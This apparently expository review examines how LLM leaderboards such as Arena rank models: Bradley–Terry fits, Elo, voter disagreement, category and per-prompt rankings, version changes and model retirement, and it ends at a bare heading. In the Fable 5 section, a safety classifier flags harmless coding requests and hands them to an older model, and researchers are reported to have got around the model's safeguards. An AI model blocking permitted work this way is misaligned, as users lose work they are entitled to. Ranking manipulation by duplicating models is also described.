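Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that the overall ranking hides groups of people with consistent but conflicting preferences, and that these groups divide mainly by language. They used the votes that Arena released in July 2025, which cover 52 models and 116 languages and include 89,193 votes with a clear winner. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to particular languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these, leaving out any subset with fewer than 50 votes.

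The paper's first piece of evidence is that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each vote preferring A to B there is another preferring B to A. (Its summary gives the figure as nearly two-thirds.) This can happen without any disagreement between groups. If every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring A's answer, A would win about 64 of 100 battles, and B's 36 wins would cancel 36 of A's, or 72% of the votes in total. When two models are equally good, nearly all the votes cancel.

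The paper also reports that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website in May 2026, and that the first would therefore beat the fiftieth in 53% of their battles. The correct figure is 57%. Moondra and colleagues define their scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, but their conversion table uses a different formula, in which the same lead means odds of 2.7 to one.

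They describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, but a small gap does not imply this. Enough votes can distinguish two closely ranked models, and 10,000 battles are plenty to detect a 57% win rate. The gap is also much larger in the dataset they analysed. Their table gives the first model 1144 points and the fiftieth 876, which implies that the first beats the fiftieth 82% of the time.

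Their main argument is that grouping votes by language makes the spread between the highest and lowest scores about 100 times larger, which they interpret as much stronger agreement within each language. But small groups produce wide spreads by chance. With 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears in about two battles on average. If a model wins both, no finite score fits best, because raising its score always makes those wins more probable.

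The reported increase is large enough to be suspect. The overall ranking spans 277 points, so a hundred times that would be 27,700 points. At that spread, the best model's odds of beating the worst would be more than a trillion trillion to one, which no set of 89,000 votes could establish. Moondra and colleagues mention a related problem with Italian prompts for creative writing. In two pairs of models, each model had battled its partner but neither model in the other pair, yet the fit still ranked all four together.

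Comparing votes grouped by language with votes grouped at random could separate real agreement from chance. Moondra and colleagues make this comparison and find wider spreads in the language groups. The comparison is convincing only if the random groups contain as few votes as the language groups, and the paper doesn't give their sizes.

The language rankings also predict the votes in their own groups better than the overall ranking does. This is unsurprising, because the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores, fitted to perhaps only 50 votes, can match chance patterns that would not recur in new votes.

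A final result has the same weakness. Moondra and colleagues found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking alone covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set assigned the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. This test is easy to pass, because any ranking with large gaps between all its scores, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote. The result therefore does not show that there are five kinds of voter.

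Language may still matter a great deal. Grok 4, third in the overall ranking, came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. That could be a real weakness, which would matter to a customer who needs Arabic, or it could be chance in a few battles. Telling which would require new votes, or votes not used to fit the ranking.

### Separate rankings for separate tasks

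Arena's main remedy is to publish category rankings. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) listed seven criteria for a hard prompt, including being specific, requiring knowledge of a field and involving several levels of reasoning. In November 2025 Arena added Arena Expert, along with eight rankings for occupational fields such as medicine, law and software. In May 2026 it divided its web development ranking by task after analysing more than 250,000 prompts, because, as Arena put it, "aggregated leaderboards obscure key performance differences". The site still shows the overall ranking by default.

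Category rankings are more relevant to someone with a particular use in mind, but they have fewer votes. A ranking based on 5.5% of the votes has confidence intervals about four times as wide as those in the overall ranking. Each category also still mixes different tasks. "Coding" includes both short scripts and large programs, and a model may be better at one than the other.

The boundaries between categories are also uncertain, because a language model assigns the prompts to them. When Arena replaced Meta's Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as the classifier, far fewer prompts counted as tests of instruction following, mainly because DeepSeek applied the label more strictly. In October 2025 Arena stopped counting prompts that merely looked like code as coding prompts, and it applied the new rule to old votes too. Relabelling prompts can therefore change a model's category score.

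The narrower the category, the fewer votes there are for ranking models. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Collecting that many on SQL would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total, which they round to roughly a million. A ranking for one type of SQL query would take even more.

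### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Frick and colleagues, who include founders of Arena, get around this shortage by training a language model to predict a ranking from the text of a prompt. They took small open models and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that produces a strength for each of 130 models. They trained the system on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The method is still a Bradley–Terry fit, but the strengths now depend on the prompt.

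The researchers tested the system on 41,507 votes that it had not been trained on. Arena's overall scores predicted these votes somewhat better than assuming equal chances for both models, and taking the prompt into account added an improvement several times as large. Because the votes were new to the system, this result is much stronger evidence that the best model depends on the prompt than the language rankings of Moondra and colleagues are. For example, the system predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do much better than the company's GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

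A company could use such a system to build a ranking for its own mix of prompts. It would collect a sample of its prompts, have the system predict the win rate for every pair of models on each one, average those win rates and fit one set of scores to the averages. For Chinese and mathematics prompts, a sample of 100 to 250 was enough to come close to the ranking from real votes. Both are large categories with plenty of votes to check the predicted ranking against, but the system would be most useful in small categories, where checking is hardest.

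In January 2025 Frick and colleagues also tested their predictions on Arena. They built a router, a program that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted strength, and entered four versions of it in anonymous battles. All four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to them. The best version led by 25 points, 1389 to 1364, equivalent to a 54% win rate. This probably overstates the router's advantage a little, because it is the lead of the best of four versions, and the researchers say chance could explain why that version did better than larger ones.

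The router also did well on LiveBench, a test whose questions have objectively correct answers. It scored higher than any of the models it could choose from, so the differences it learned from votes were not only matters of taste.

The method still assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for each prompt. Frick and colleagues note that cycles would invalidate their proof that the router chooses the best model. The method also gives everyone who sends the same prompt the same ranking, even if their tastes conflict. And it needs votes on a new model before it can learn which prompts that model answers well.

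### Should a repeated prompt count every time?

People send some prompts to Arena repeatedly. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of the prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Around 2.1% were versions of "hi" in various languages. Other repeated prompts were well-known tests, such as asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". These tests became more common when new models came out, and they surged in August 2024 around the time of an update to GPT-4o. Many other repeats came from people who sent the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day.

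Without a limit on repeated prompts, the answer to a single puzzle could noticeably affect a model's score. Developers could also raise their own model's score by sending many prompts that suit it, a strategy that *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests on public vote data. Arena's filter for repeats applies only to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, and it matches copies by a hash, a short code computed from the text. Rewording a prompt normally changes its hash, so the filter can miss reworded repeats.

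Removing copies also leaves a broader imbalance, because thousands of different coding questions may test much the same skill. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens if developers care only about their models' ratings. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt called on those skills in different proportions. A model's rating was its average advantage over the other models across all prompts.

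Improving a skill raises such a rating in proportion to how often prompts call for that skill. If coding has a weight of 40% in the average prompt and poetry 10%, the same improvement raises the rating four times as much in coding as in poetry. In 32 runs of the simulation, each new model was built to get the highest rating, and the models increasingly specialized in the skills that the initial prompts overrepresented. Adding new prompts chosen to separate the models as clearly as possible worsened this specialization. Real developers also have customers and other tests to consider, so the simulation shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

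Liu and colleagues propose a rating based on a game with three players. The first chooses a prompt, the second chooses a model, and the third chooses a rival model to beat it. The first player earns points when the two models' answers differ clearly in quality, and the second tries to win the comparison. Players may choose at random, favoring some options over others. Each model is rated by how well it would do at an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Identical prompts share the weight that one copy would have had, so adding copies doesn't change the ratings.

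Liu and colleagues tried this on 500 difficult Arena prompts and 17 models, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in both the usual ranking and the equilibrium ranking. When they added 250 copies of prompts on which it did badly, it fell far down the usual ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies. They acknowledge that the order of the models is not reliable, because AI judges tend to favour their own answers. The effect of the copies is more informative, since the judge's verdicts on the original prompts did not change.

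However, if a thousand people ask for help with the same kind of email, a ranking meant to reflect what people need should arguably count all thousand requests. Liu and colleagues recognize that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their method gives most of the weight to a small number of prompts that separate the strongest models, rather than weighting prompts by popularity.

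The method would also be hard to apply to Arena's votes. It needs a verdict on every pair of models for every prompt, and with eight ratings each, the experiment took more than half a million judgments. On Arena, a prompt usually gets one vote on one pair, so an AI judge would have to supply almost all the verdicts.

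## What does the ranking do when voters disagree?

People who send the same prompt can want different answers. Suppose 100 people ask how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. Sixty want a thorough answer and 40 want one line. Model L writes long answers and model S writes short ones, so L wins 60 of the 100 battles and the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a 70-point lead.

L would get the same lead whether 60 of the 100 people prefer its answers and 40 don't, or all 100 have identical tastes and each has a 60% chance of preferring its answer. L is the wrong choice for 40 people in the first case but the better choice for everyone in the second, and collecting more votes of the same kind will not show which case holds.

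### Why the order follows average win rates

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when voters disagree, the Bradley–Terry ranking still matches the ranking by Borda count, or average win rate. They studied chatbot training on human ratings, where developers use the same formula. The result holds if every pair of models is compared equally often, a condition that Arena's reweighting is meant to imitate.

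The proof takes a few lines. Write s for a model's fitted strength, w for the sum of its win rates against each of the other models, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so for any model i

w_i = sum over the other models j of σ(s_i − s_j)

Now add ½ to both sides, as if each model also played itself and won half the time:

w_i + ½ = sum over all models j of σ(s_i − s_j)

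The right-hand side is now the same function of s_i for every model, and it rises as s_i rises, so a model with a higher w must have a higher s. Dividing w by the number of opponents gives the average win rate, so ranking models by s gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. Arena's extra terms for style and position make this match approximate.

In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Arena's voters never rank all the models, but their pooled votes produce the same order that a Borda election would.

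### How a third model can swap two others

Suppose a third model, T, joins L and S. Its answers are as short as S's but worse. The 60 people who want detail rank the models L, S, T, and the 40 who want brevity rank them S, T, L.

| Model | Points from 60 voters who want detail | Points from 40 voters who want brevity | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 120 | 0 | 60% |
| S | 60 | 80 | 70% |
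| T | 0 | 40 | 20% |

L led S by 70 Arena points before T was added, but now S leads L by 53. No voter has changed their mind about L or S, and L still wins 60% of direct battles between the two. S gains on L because everyone prefers S to T, while only voters who want detail prefer L to T.

If adding a model T can change the order of two other models, the ranking rule violates what voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This could not happen if one strength per model accurately described every pair. The size of the effect in practice therefore depends on how far real votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

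*Leaderboard Hacking* measured this on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, the researchers found the competitor whose duplication would help it most and added ten copies of that competitor, along with its battles. Models typically rose one to seven places, and one jumped from 19th to 4th. These results are close to worst cases because the researchers always chose the most helpful competitor. But labs often release several similar models, so a list can fill up with near-copies even if nobody is trying to exploit the rule.

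A vote also doesn't record how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information could determine whether they can afford college, but the majority's mild preference wins the vote.

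No formula can recover how much each voter gains or loses from votes alone. Suppose half of users gain 3 units of benefit by switching from model A to model B and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If half instead gain 1 and the other half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. The votes split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

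### Two crowds with identical results

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example in which pooled votes hide a large dissatisfied group. It has six models, A to F, and two imaginary crowds:

| Crowd | Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Split | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

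In both crowds, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the battles in each of the 15 pairs. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F for both crowds.

Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the mixed crowd will find their favourite, because it is A, B or C, but 40% of users in the split crowd will be choosing among the three models they like least.

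Distinguishing the crowds requires several votes from each person. In the split crowd, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas in the mixed crowd, some people who prefer A to B also prefer C to B.

### A ranking that represents large minorities

To rule out results like the one in the split crowd, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard called local stability from the theory of electing committees. A set of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model in the set. The idea is that a group of more than 1/k of users who agree on a model should get one of the list's k places.

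In the split crowd, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C. That is more than a third, so the top three is not stable. Replacing C with F would make it stable, since everyone would then have their favourite on the list. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all meet the standard.

The proposed mechanism chooses models in rounds. In each round, it compares many small sets of models and picks the one that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. The platform asks users for more votes to find out who is satisfied. A user counts as satisfied if they like their favourite model in the chosen set at least as much as their favourite in roughly a quarter or more of the alternative sets. The next round chooses models only for the users who are still dissatisfied.

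Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a ranking in two ways. The first builds sets of increasing size, such as one, two, four and eight models, and lists the models in the order in which they first appear. The second adds one model per round. Only the first method has a strong mathematical guarantee, which is that at most about 64/k of users prefer an excluded model to every model in the top k. This rules out nothing until k exceeds 64, so for a list of 20 models, the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

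For their main simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues used the votes Arena released in July 2025. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then generated artificial users, each with a complete ranking that varied randomly around one category's ranking. When the variation was small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability in its top four and its top five. When it was moderate, only the top five did, and when it was large, there were no violations, because no large group shared a favourite. Both new rankings were stable at every length.

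The neglected users probably wanted an earlier version of the model that already topped the list. Two categories that supply 30% of the artificial users rank the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while the overall ranking puts that preview sixth and the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro first. These users lose little if the preview is missing, but local stability gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one.

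The simulation also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking and always votes according to it. Real users don't, because the best model depends partly on the prompt, as Frick and colleagues found. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest making the task part of a user's type. But then a person who changes tasks would change type between votes, and the mechanism requires several consistent votes from the same user. The artificial users also stand for categories of prompt, so the simulation measures disagreement between tasks more than disagreement between people.

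Arena could not apply the mechanism to its existing votes, because the mechanism chooses each new pair based on the same user's earlier answers. In one run, the version with growing sets needed 39,080 users, who cast a median of 24 votes each. The version that adds one model at a time needed 74,150 users, who cast a median of five.

### Who votes?

Arena counts each vote separately, so someone who votes 50 times has 50 times the influence of someone who votes once. Moondra and colleagues point out that the votes Arena released in July 2025 do not identify the voter. The public also knows little about the voters' age, country or work. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that pooled votes may reflect the values of the most active or dominant groups, particularly on political subjects.

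Scale AI, a company that supplies human-checked data to AI developers, runs a similar ranking, SEAL Showdown, whose verified users give some idea of who volunteers to vote. They do work for Scale and get free access to leading models through its chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare two answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or older, and 88.6% had a college degree. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe.

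Users with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the Showdown votes, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate. About 60% of participants had three battles or fewer, which is too few for even the less demanding of Haghtalab and colleagues' methods. Arena's crowd may differ, because its visitors come to a site for comparing models, while Scale's contributors are already using a chat application for other things.

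An early Arena release included labels showing which user cast each vote. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used these labels to fit a separate ranking for each of the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted in at least 25 battles. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

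Their data can't support such a strong conclusion. Like the smallest language rankings, a personal ranking based on 25 battles among 20 models would be mostly noise even if everyone had the same tastes. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 suggests that the choice of formula matters a great deal with so little data. The researchers tested whether the average correlation differed from zero, but as with the language rankings, equally small random batches of votes would be a better comparison.

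### How much do groups of people differ?

Groups provide more votes than individuals do. The largest study with a known sample is HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns and picked a winner.

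Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, coming first in the 55-and-over group in both countries.

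Some of this movement is chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or fewer than 200 appearances per model, and Magistral was one of several models whose overall scores were too close to separate. But chance affects the ethnic and political rankings too, so the larger shift for age is probably at least partly real. If Arena's voters are as young as Scale's, its ranking will lean towards models that younger people like. Prolific, however, has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited samples matter.

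Occupation is harder to separate from the prompts. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 108,176 Showdown battles with voters sorted into 12 professional categories. A statistical model predicted votes better when it included the voter's profession, even after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. The test statistic was 305, whereas chance alone would give about 209 on average.

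Such a result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but spread over a hundred thousand votes, it improves the prediction of each one only very slightly. Particular groups may still differ more. In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers gave all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher scores than other voters did.

The engineers may have been judging different questions, though. Gu and colleagues also found that professionals ask harder questions in their own field. People in technical jobs sent half of the questions about managing large-scale computing infrastructure, compared with 30% of technology questions overall. Controlling for a broad topic such as software does not remove that difference. Isolating taste would require engineers and others to judge the same pairs of answers.

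### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking can still be accurate when voters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average benefit if differences in taste behave like random noise that is independent across models and has the same spread for each. The order can be wrong when tastes for different models are linked, as when people who dislike S's short answers also dislike T's.

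The leading model may also be the same for most groups. HUMAINE weighted its groups to match the census and found a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall. Someone who wanted only the top model would have lost little by ignoring the group rankings, although the order below it was less certain.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much voters lose when a single choice is made for all of them. They used 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much voters value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how widely these values vary. Accuracy mattered most on average, but some voters cared about it much more than others.

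They then simulated a choice among ten models. If everyone gets the same model, the best choice is Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each user instead gets the model that suits them best overall, 53% get a different one. These personal choices win only 55% of battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, equivalent to a 35-point lead. The 55% counts users who keep Gemini as winning half their battles, so the win rate among those who switch is about 59%. In a more realistic version, where the system had to learn each user's tastes from 40 earlier votes, the overall win rate fell to 53%.

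The gain was larger when the system used the user's tastes to pick the best of ten finished answers to each prompt. Its picks won 65% of the time, and most of the improvement came from tailoring the choice to the user. This suggests that people's tastes differ, but that a ranking of models, even a personal one, captures only a small part of the difference because each model's answers vary so much from prompt to prompt. These win rates were predicted from the fitted tastes, rather than measured by having people vote on the chosen answers.

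A single ranking is also easy to read and doesn't require voters to reveal anything about themselves. It shows which model wins most often against the other models on the list, averaged over the votes. That is close to what a company needs to know when choosing one chatbot for a varied workforce, if its staff and their prompts resemble Arena's voters and prompts.

Separate rankings for groups of voters, like category rankings, have fewer votes each. Splitting voters by three age groups and 12 professions would produce 36 rankings, and if the votes were spread evenly, each would have confidence intervals six times as wide as the overall ranking's. Scale AI already offers rankings by country, education, profession, language and age.

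Petrova and colleagues used a compromise that wastes fewer votes. They gave each model one overall strength plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, and estimated the strengths and adjustments together from all the votes. Their method keeps an adjustment close to zero unless the group's votes provide clear evidence for a larger one, so groups with little data stay near the overall ranking. Arena could do the same if it asked voters a few questions about themselves.

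## Does a score stay valid as models, voters and opponents change?

Arena collects votes over months and years, during which the voters, the prompts and sometimes the models themselves change. Elo can follow these changes because it gives recent results more weight, whereas Bradley–Terry gives old and new votes the same weight.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of 900 battles. X's developer then alters it, and it wins only 45% of the next 300. Bradley–Terry pools all 1,200 votes and puts X 44 points ahead, with a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, although the altered X should be 35 points behind. An Elo rating with K = 4 would put X about 32 points behind on average, but luck in the latest votes would typically move the gap some 26 points from that average.

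### How the order of games moves an Elo rating

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied how the order of games affects Elo ratings, shortly before Arena stopped using Elo. It simulated 1,000 games between two models of fixed strength, then shuffled the same results into as many as 10,000 orders and recomputed the ratings each time. When the better model won at least 60% of its games, a single order usually gave a stable ranking. When it won 51% or 55%, the two ratings kept crossing. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the ratings stable.

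Elo's update formula keeps ratings fluctuating however many games the models play. With K = 16, one of the values tested, the rating gap between two closely matched models typically strays about 50 points from its average. A model that beats another 55% of the time has a true lead of only 35 points, so Elo would rank the weaker model first about a quarter of the time. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes such errors to the algorithm, not the data.

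A small K has the opposite problem. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, C finished 19 points above B, even after averaging over 100 orders. B had lost points to A, and the updates were too slow to bring C down. With K = 16 and the same averaging, B finished ahead.

Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. The order of the votes hardly mattered for two Flan models, whose votes split 64–36, but it did for two Dolly models, whose votes split 51–49. Shuffling the votes can't fix an unlucky sample, though. A model with a true win rate of 51% will lose most of 1,000 games about one time in four, and then the wrong model tends to rank higher whatever the order.

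For models that stay fixed, then, Bradley–Terry is the better choice. The question is how often they do.

### Claude Fable 5 and the votes of June 2026

On 12 July 2026, Arena recomputed the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The LMArena changelog gives no reason for excluding the earlier votes.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more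 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The name "Fable 5" therefore referred to a mixture of two models whose proportions had changed. At launch, Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. Suppose Fable 5 itself would win 65% of battles against a typical rival and Opus 4.8 would win 55%. If the share of requests going to Opus rose from 5% to 20%, the combined win rate would fall from 64.5% to 63%, a loss of 11 Arena points with no change to either model's weights.

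Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, ran its benchmarks on both releases. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on software engineering, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on office tasks for agents barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A model's score can therefore go out of date for one kind of work while staying accurate for another.

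Dropping the June votes was a sensible correction and discarded little data, since they came from three days of public access plus any earlier anonymous testing. But Arena did not list its text leaderboard among those it recomputed, so the text score may still combine votes from before and after the change. The model that answers blocked requests has also changed since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 in that role, and Arena had logged no second reset by late October.

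Outsiders may struggle to notice such changes. Arena's voters learn only a model's name, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even before the suspension, professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name.

### Other changes of version

The same changelog lists several less dramatic cases. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator, grok-imagine-image, and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone tracking the score by name would have seen one model's score replaced by another's. In August, Arena replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models, which it had measured through the hosting company fal.ai, with scores from the models' own service. In September 2025, it had listed differently hosted versions of another image generator, Seedream 4, as separate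 models.

That month Arena also introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The tag indicates that the score may shift as prompts and votes change after launch, and it stays until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* had proposed a narrower rule, which would have marked scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. The tag Arena adopted applies regardless of how many models were tested, but Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough to remove it.

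Arena now requires developers who offer a model before its official launch to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. This covers a switch at release, but a developer that quietly alters a model six months later creates the same problem for the fit, and the change won't show up in a tag that has already been removed.

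### Voters have become harder to please

Voters may change how they judge a model even if the model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed model versions. On average, 17.1% of votes rejected both answers as bad, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs met often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose for every one of these pairs, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

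The rise remained after the researchers controlled for language, difficulty and content, and it also appeared on easy English prompts, so harder prompts alone probably don't explain it. New voters don't fully explain it either, because the same voter judging the same pair became harsher by 2.3 points a month. The data identify voters by network address, though, so people sharing an office could be counted as one voter. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which fits the idea that everyone's expectations rise as AI in general improves.

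Voters were less often satisfied with either answer, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. That stable share matters more for a ranking than the drop in satisfaction.

Votes that reject both answers still affect the scores somewhat, because Arena's traditional method counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Leaving ordinary ties aside, suppose A wins 60% of the votes that name a winner. A leads by 59 points if 15.5% of all votes reject both answers, and by 54 if 23.3% do. The order stays the same, but gaps measured later are slightly too small compared with earlier ones.

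Arena has also changed who may vote. Until early 2026, members of its Discord chat community could judge videos that other people had requested. Since voting moved to the website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. In March, Arena dropped its separate ranking based on votes by prompt authors because all votes now came from them.

A popular new model can also change the prompts. When Google's image generator "nano-banana" drew crowds to Arena in August 2025, some visitors asked for pictures in the vision arena, where models could read images but not produce them. Arena filtered out those votes the next month and soon did the same in the text arena. In 2026, Arena began converting chats into battles, which shifted the mix of prompts again, towards coding and longer requests.

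### Comparing models that never met

A model that left Arena in 2024 has never faced one released in 2026. The fit compares them by adding up the score gaps along a chain of models in which each faced the next.

Suppose each model in a chain of four wins 60% of 1,000 battles against the next. Each gap is 70 points, plus or minus 22, and the total gap between the first and last models is 211, plus or minus 38. The uncertainty grows more slowly than the chain because the random errors partly cancel. But a bias in the same direction at every link adds up. If each gap is 5 points too small, the total is 15 points too small, and more votes will not correct this. Real leaderboards have many parallel chains, which reduces the random error further but does not remove any bias they share.

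If no chain of battles connects two groups of models, their scores can't be compared. Suppose the models of 2024 battled only each other, and so did those of 2026. Adding 100 points to every model in the newer group would leave the predicted result of every recorded battle unchanged, so the votes can't determine the gap between the groups. If the groups did battle but the newer one won every time, no finite gap would fit best, just as no finite score fits best for a model that has won all its battles. A unique set of scores therefore requires that, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other.

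A connection that rests on only a few matches meets this condition but is of little use. If the only link between two eras were a pair of models that were compared ten times, with a 6–4 result, the estimated 70-point gap between them would have a margin of error of roughly 220 points.

### What happens when Arena retires a model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 243 public models and found that Arena had reduced the sampling rate of 205 to almost nothing by spring 2025, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. Between 158 and 196 models, most of the 243, were retired without being listed. The paper describes all 205 as "silently" retired, but it also states that the 47 were among the 243, so at least nine models must be in both groups (205 + 47 = 252).

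About 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models were retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models. This difference is modest given how common retirement was in all three groups, though the paper calls open models far more likely to be retired.

The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models on two kinds of task, with the first 1,000 mostly of one kind and the rest mostly of the other. Retiring model D halfway through produced a completely different ranking from keeping it in. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second, so on an even mix B would win 55%, which implies a lead of 35 points. If D leaves halfway through, the comparison between them rests mostly on the first task, where B's 90% win rate implies a lead of 382 points.

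The simulation shows how the error can arise but not how large it is on Arena, because swings from 90% to 20% are much larger than any the researchers measured between real models. The ranking they treat as correct is also an average over the whole simulated history, so it would be out of date for someone whose prompts are all of the newer kind, even if D were still taking part.

In a second simulation, seven models played 2,000 battles. The fitted ranking matched the true order when every model could meet every other, but it put the bottom four in the wrong order when each could meet only a few opponents. The researchers warn that model retirements could break up Arena's network of comparisons in this way, but they do not show that this has happened.

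Arena partly addresses this by keeping old votes on retired models, though it stops collecting new ones. In August 2025 it explained that battles against models no longer shown still help to estimate the strengths of the rest. The old votes still link retired models to others, but they reflect the prompts and voters of the time when they were cast.

Arena's reweighting can't fix that, because a 2024 vote isn't evidence about 2026 prompts, whatever its weight. Giving rare pairings more weight may even increase the influence of old votes, if Arena stopped pairing the two models early on.

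In its reply to the paper, LMArena did not dispute the count of 205. It promised to explain retirements more clearly and to mark retired models. Arena now publishes a list of every model it withdraws from battles, which answers the complaint about secrecy. It may retire a model that is no longer publicly available, that has a newer version in the same series, or that several developers have beaten on both price and score. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main proposal, which was to retire the bottom 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source models) so that no group loses more than its share.

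### Can you compare a 2024 score with a 2026 one?

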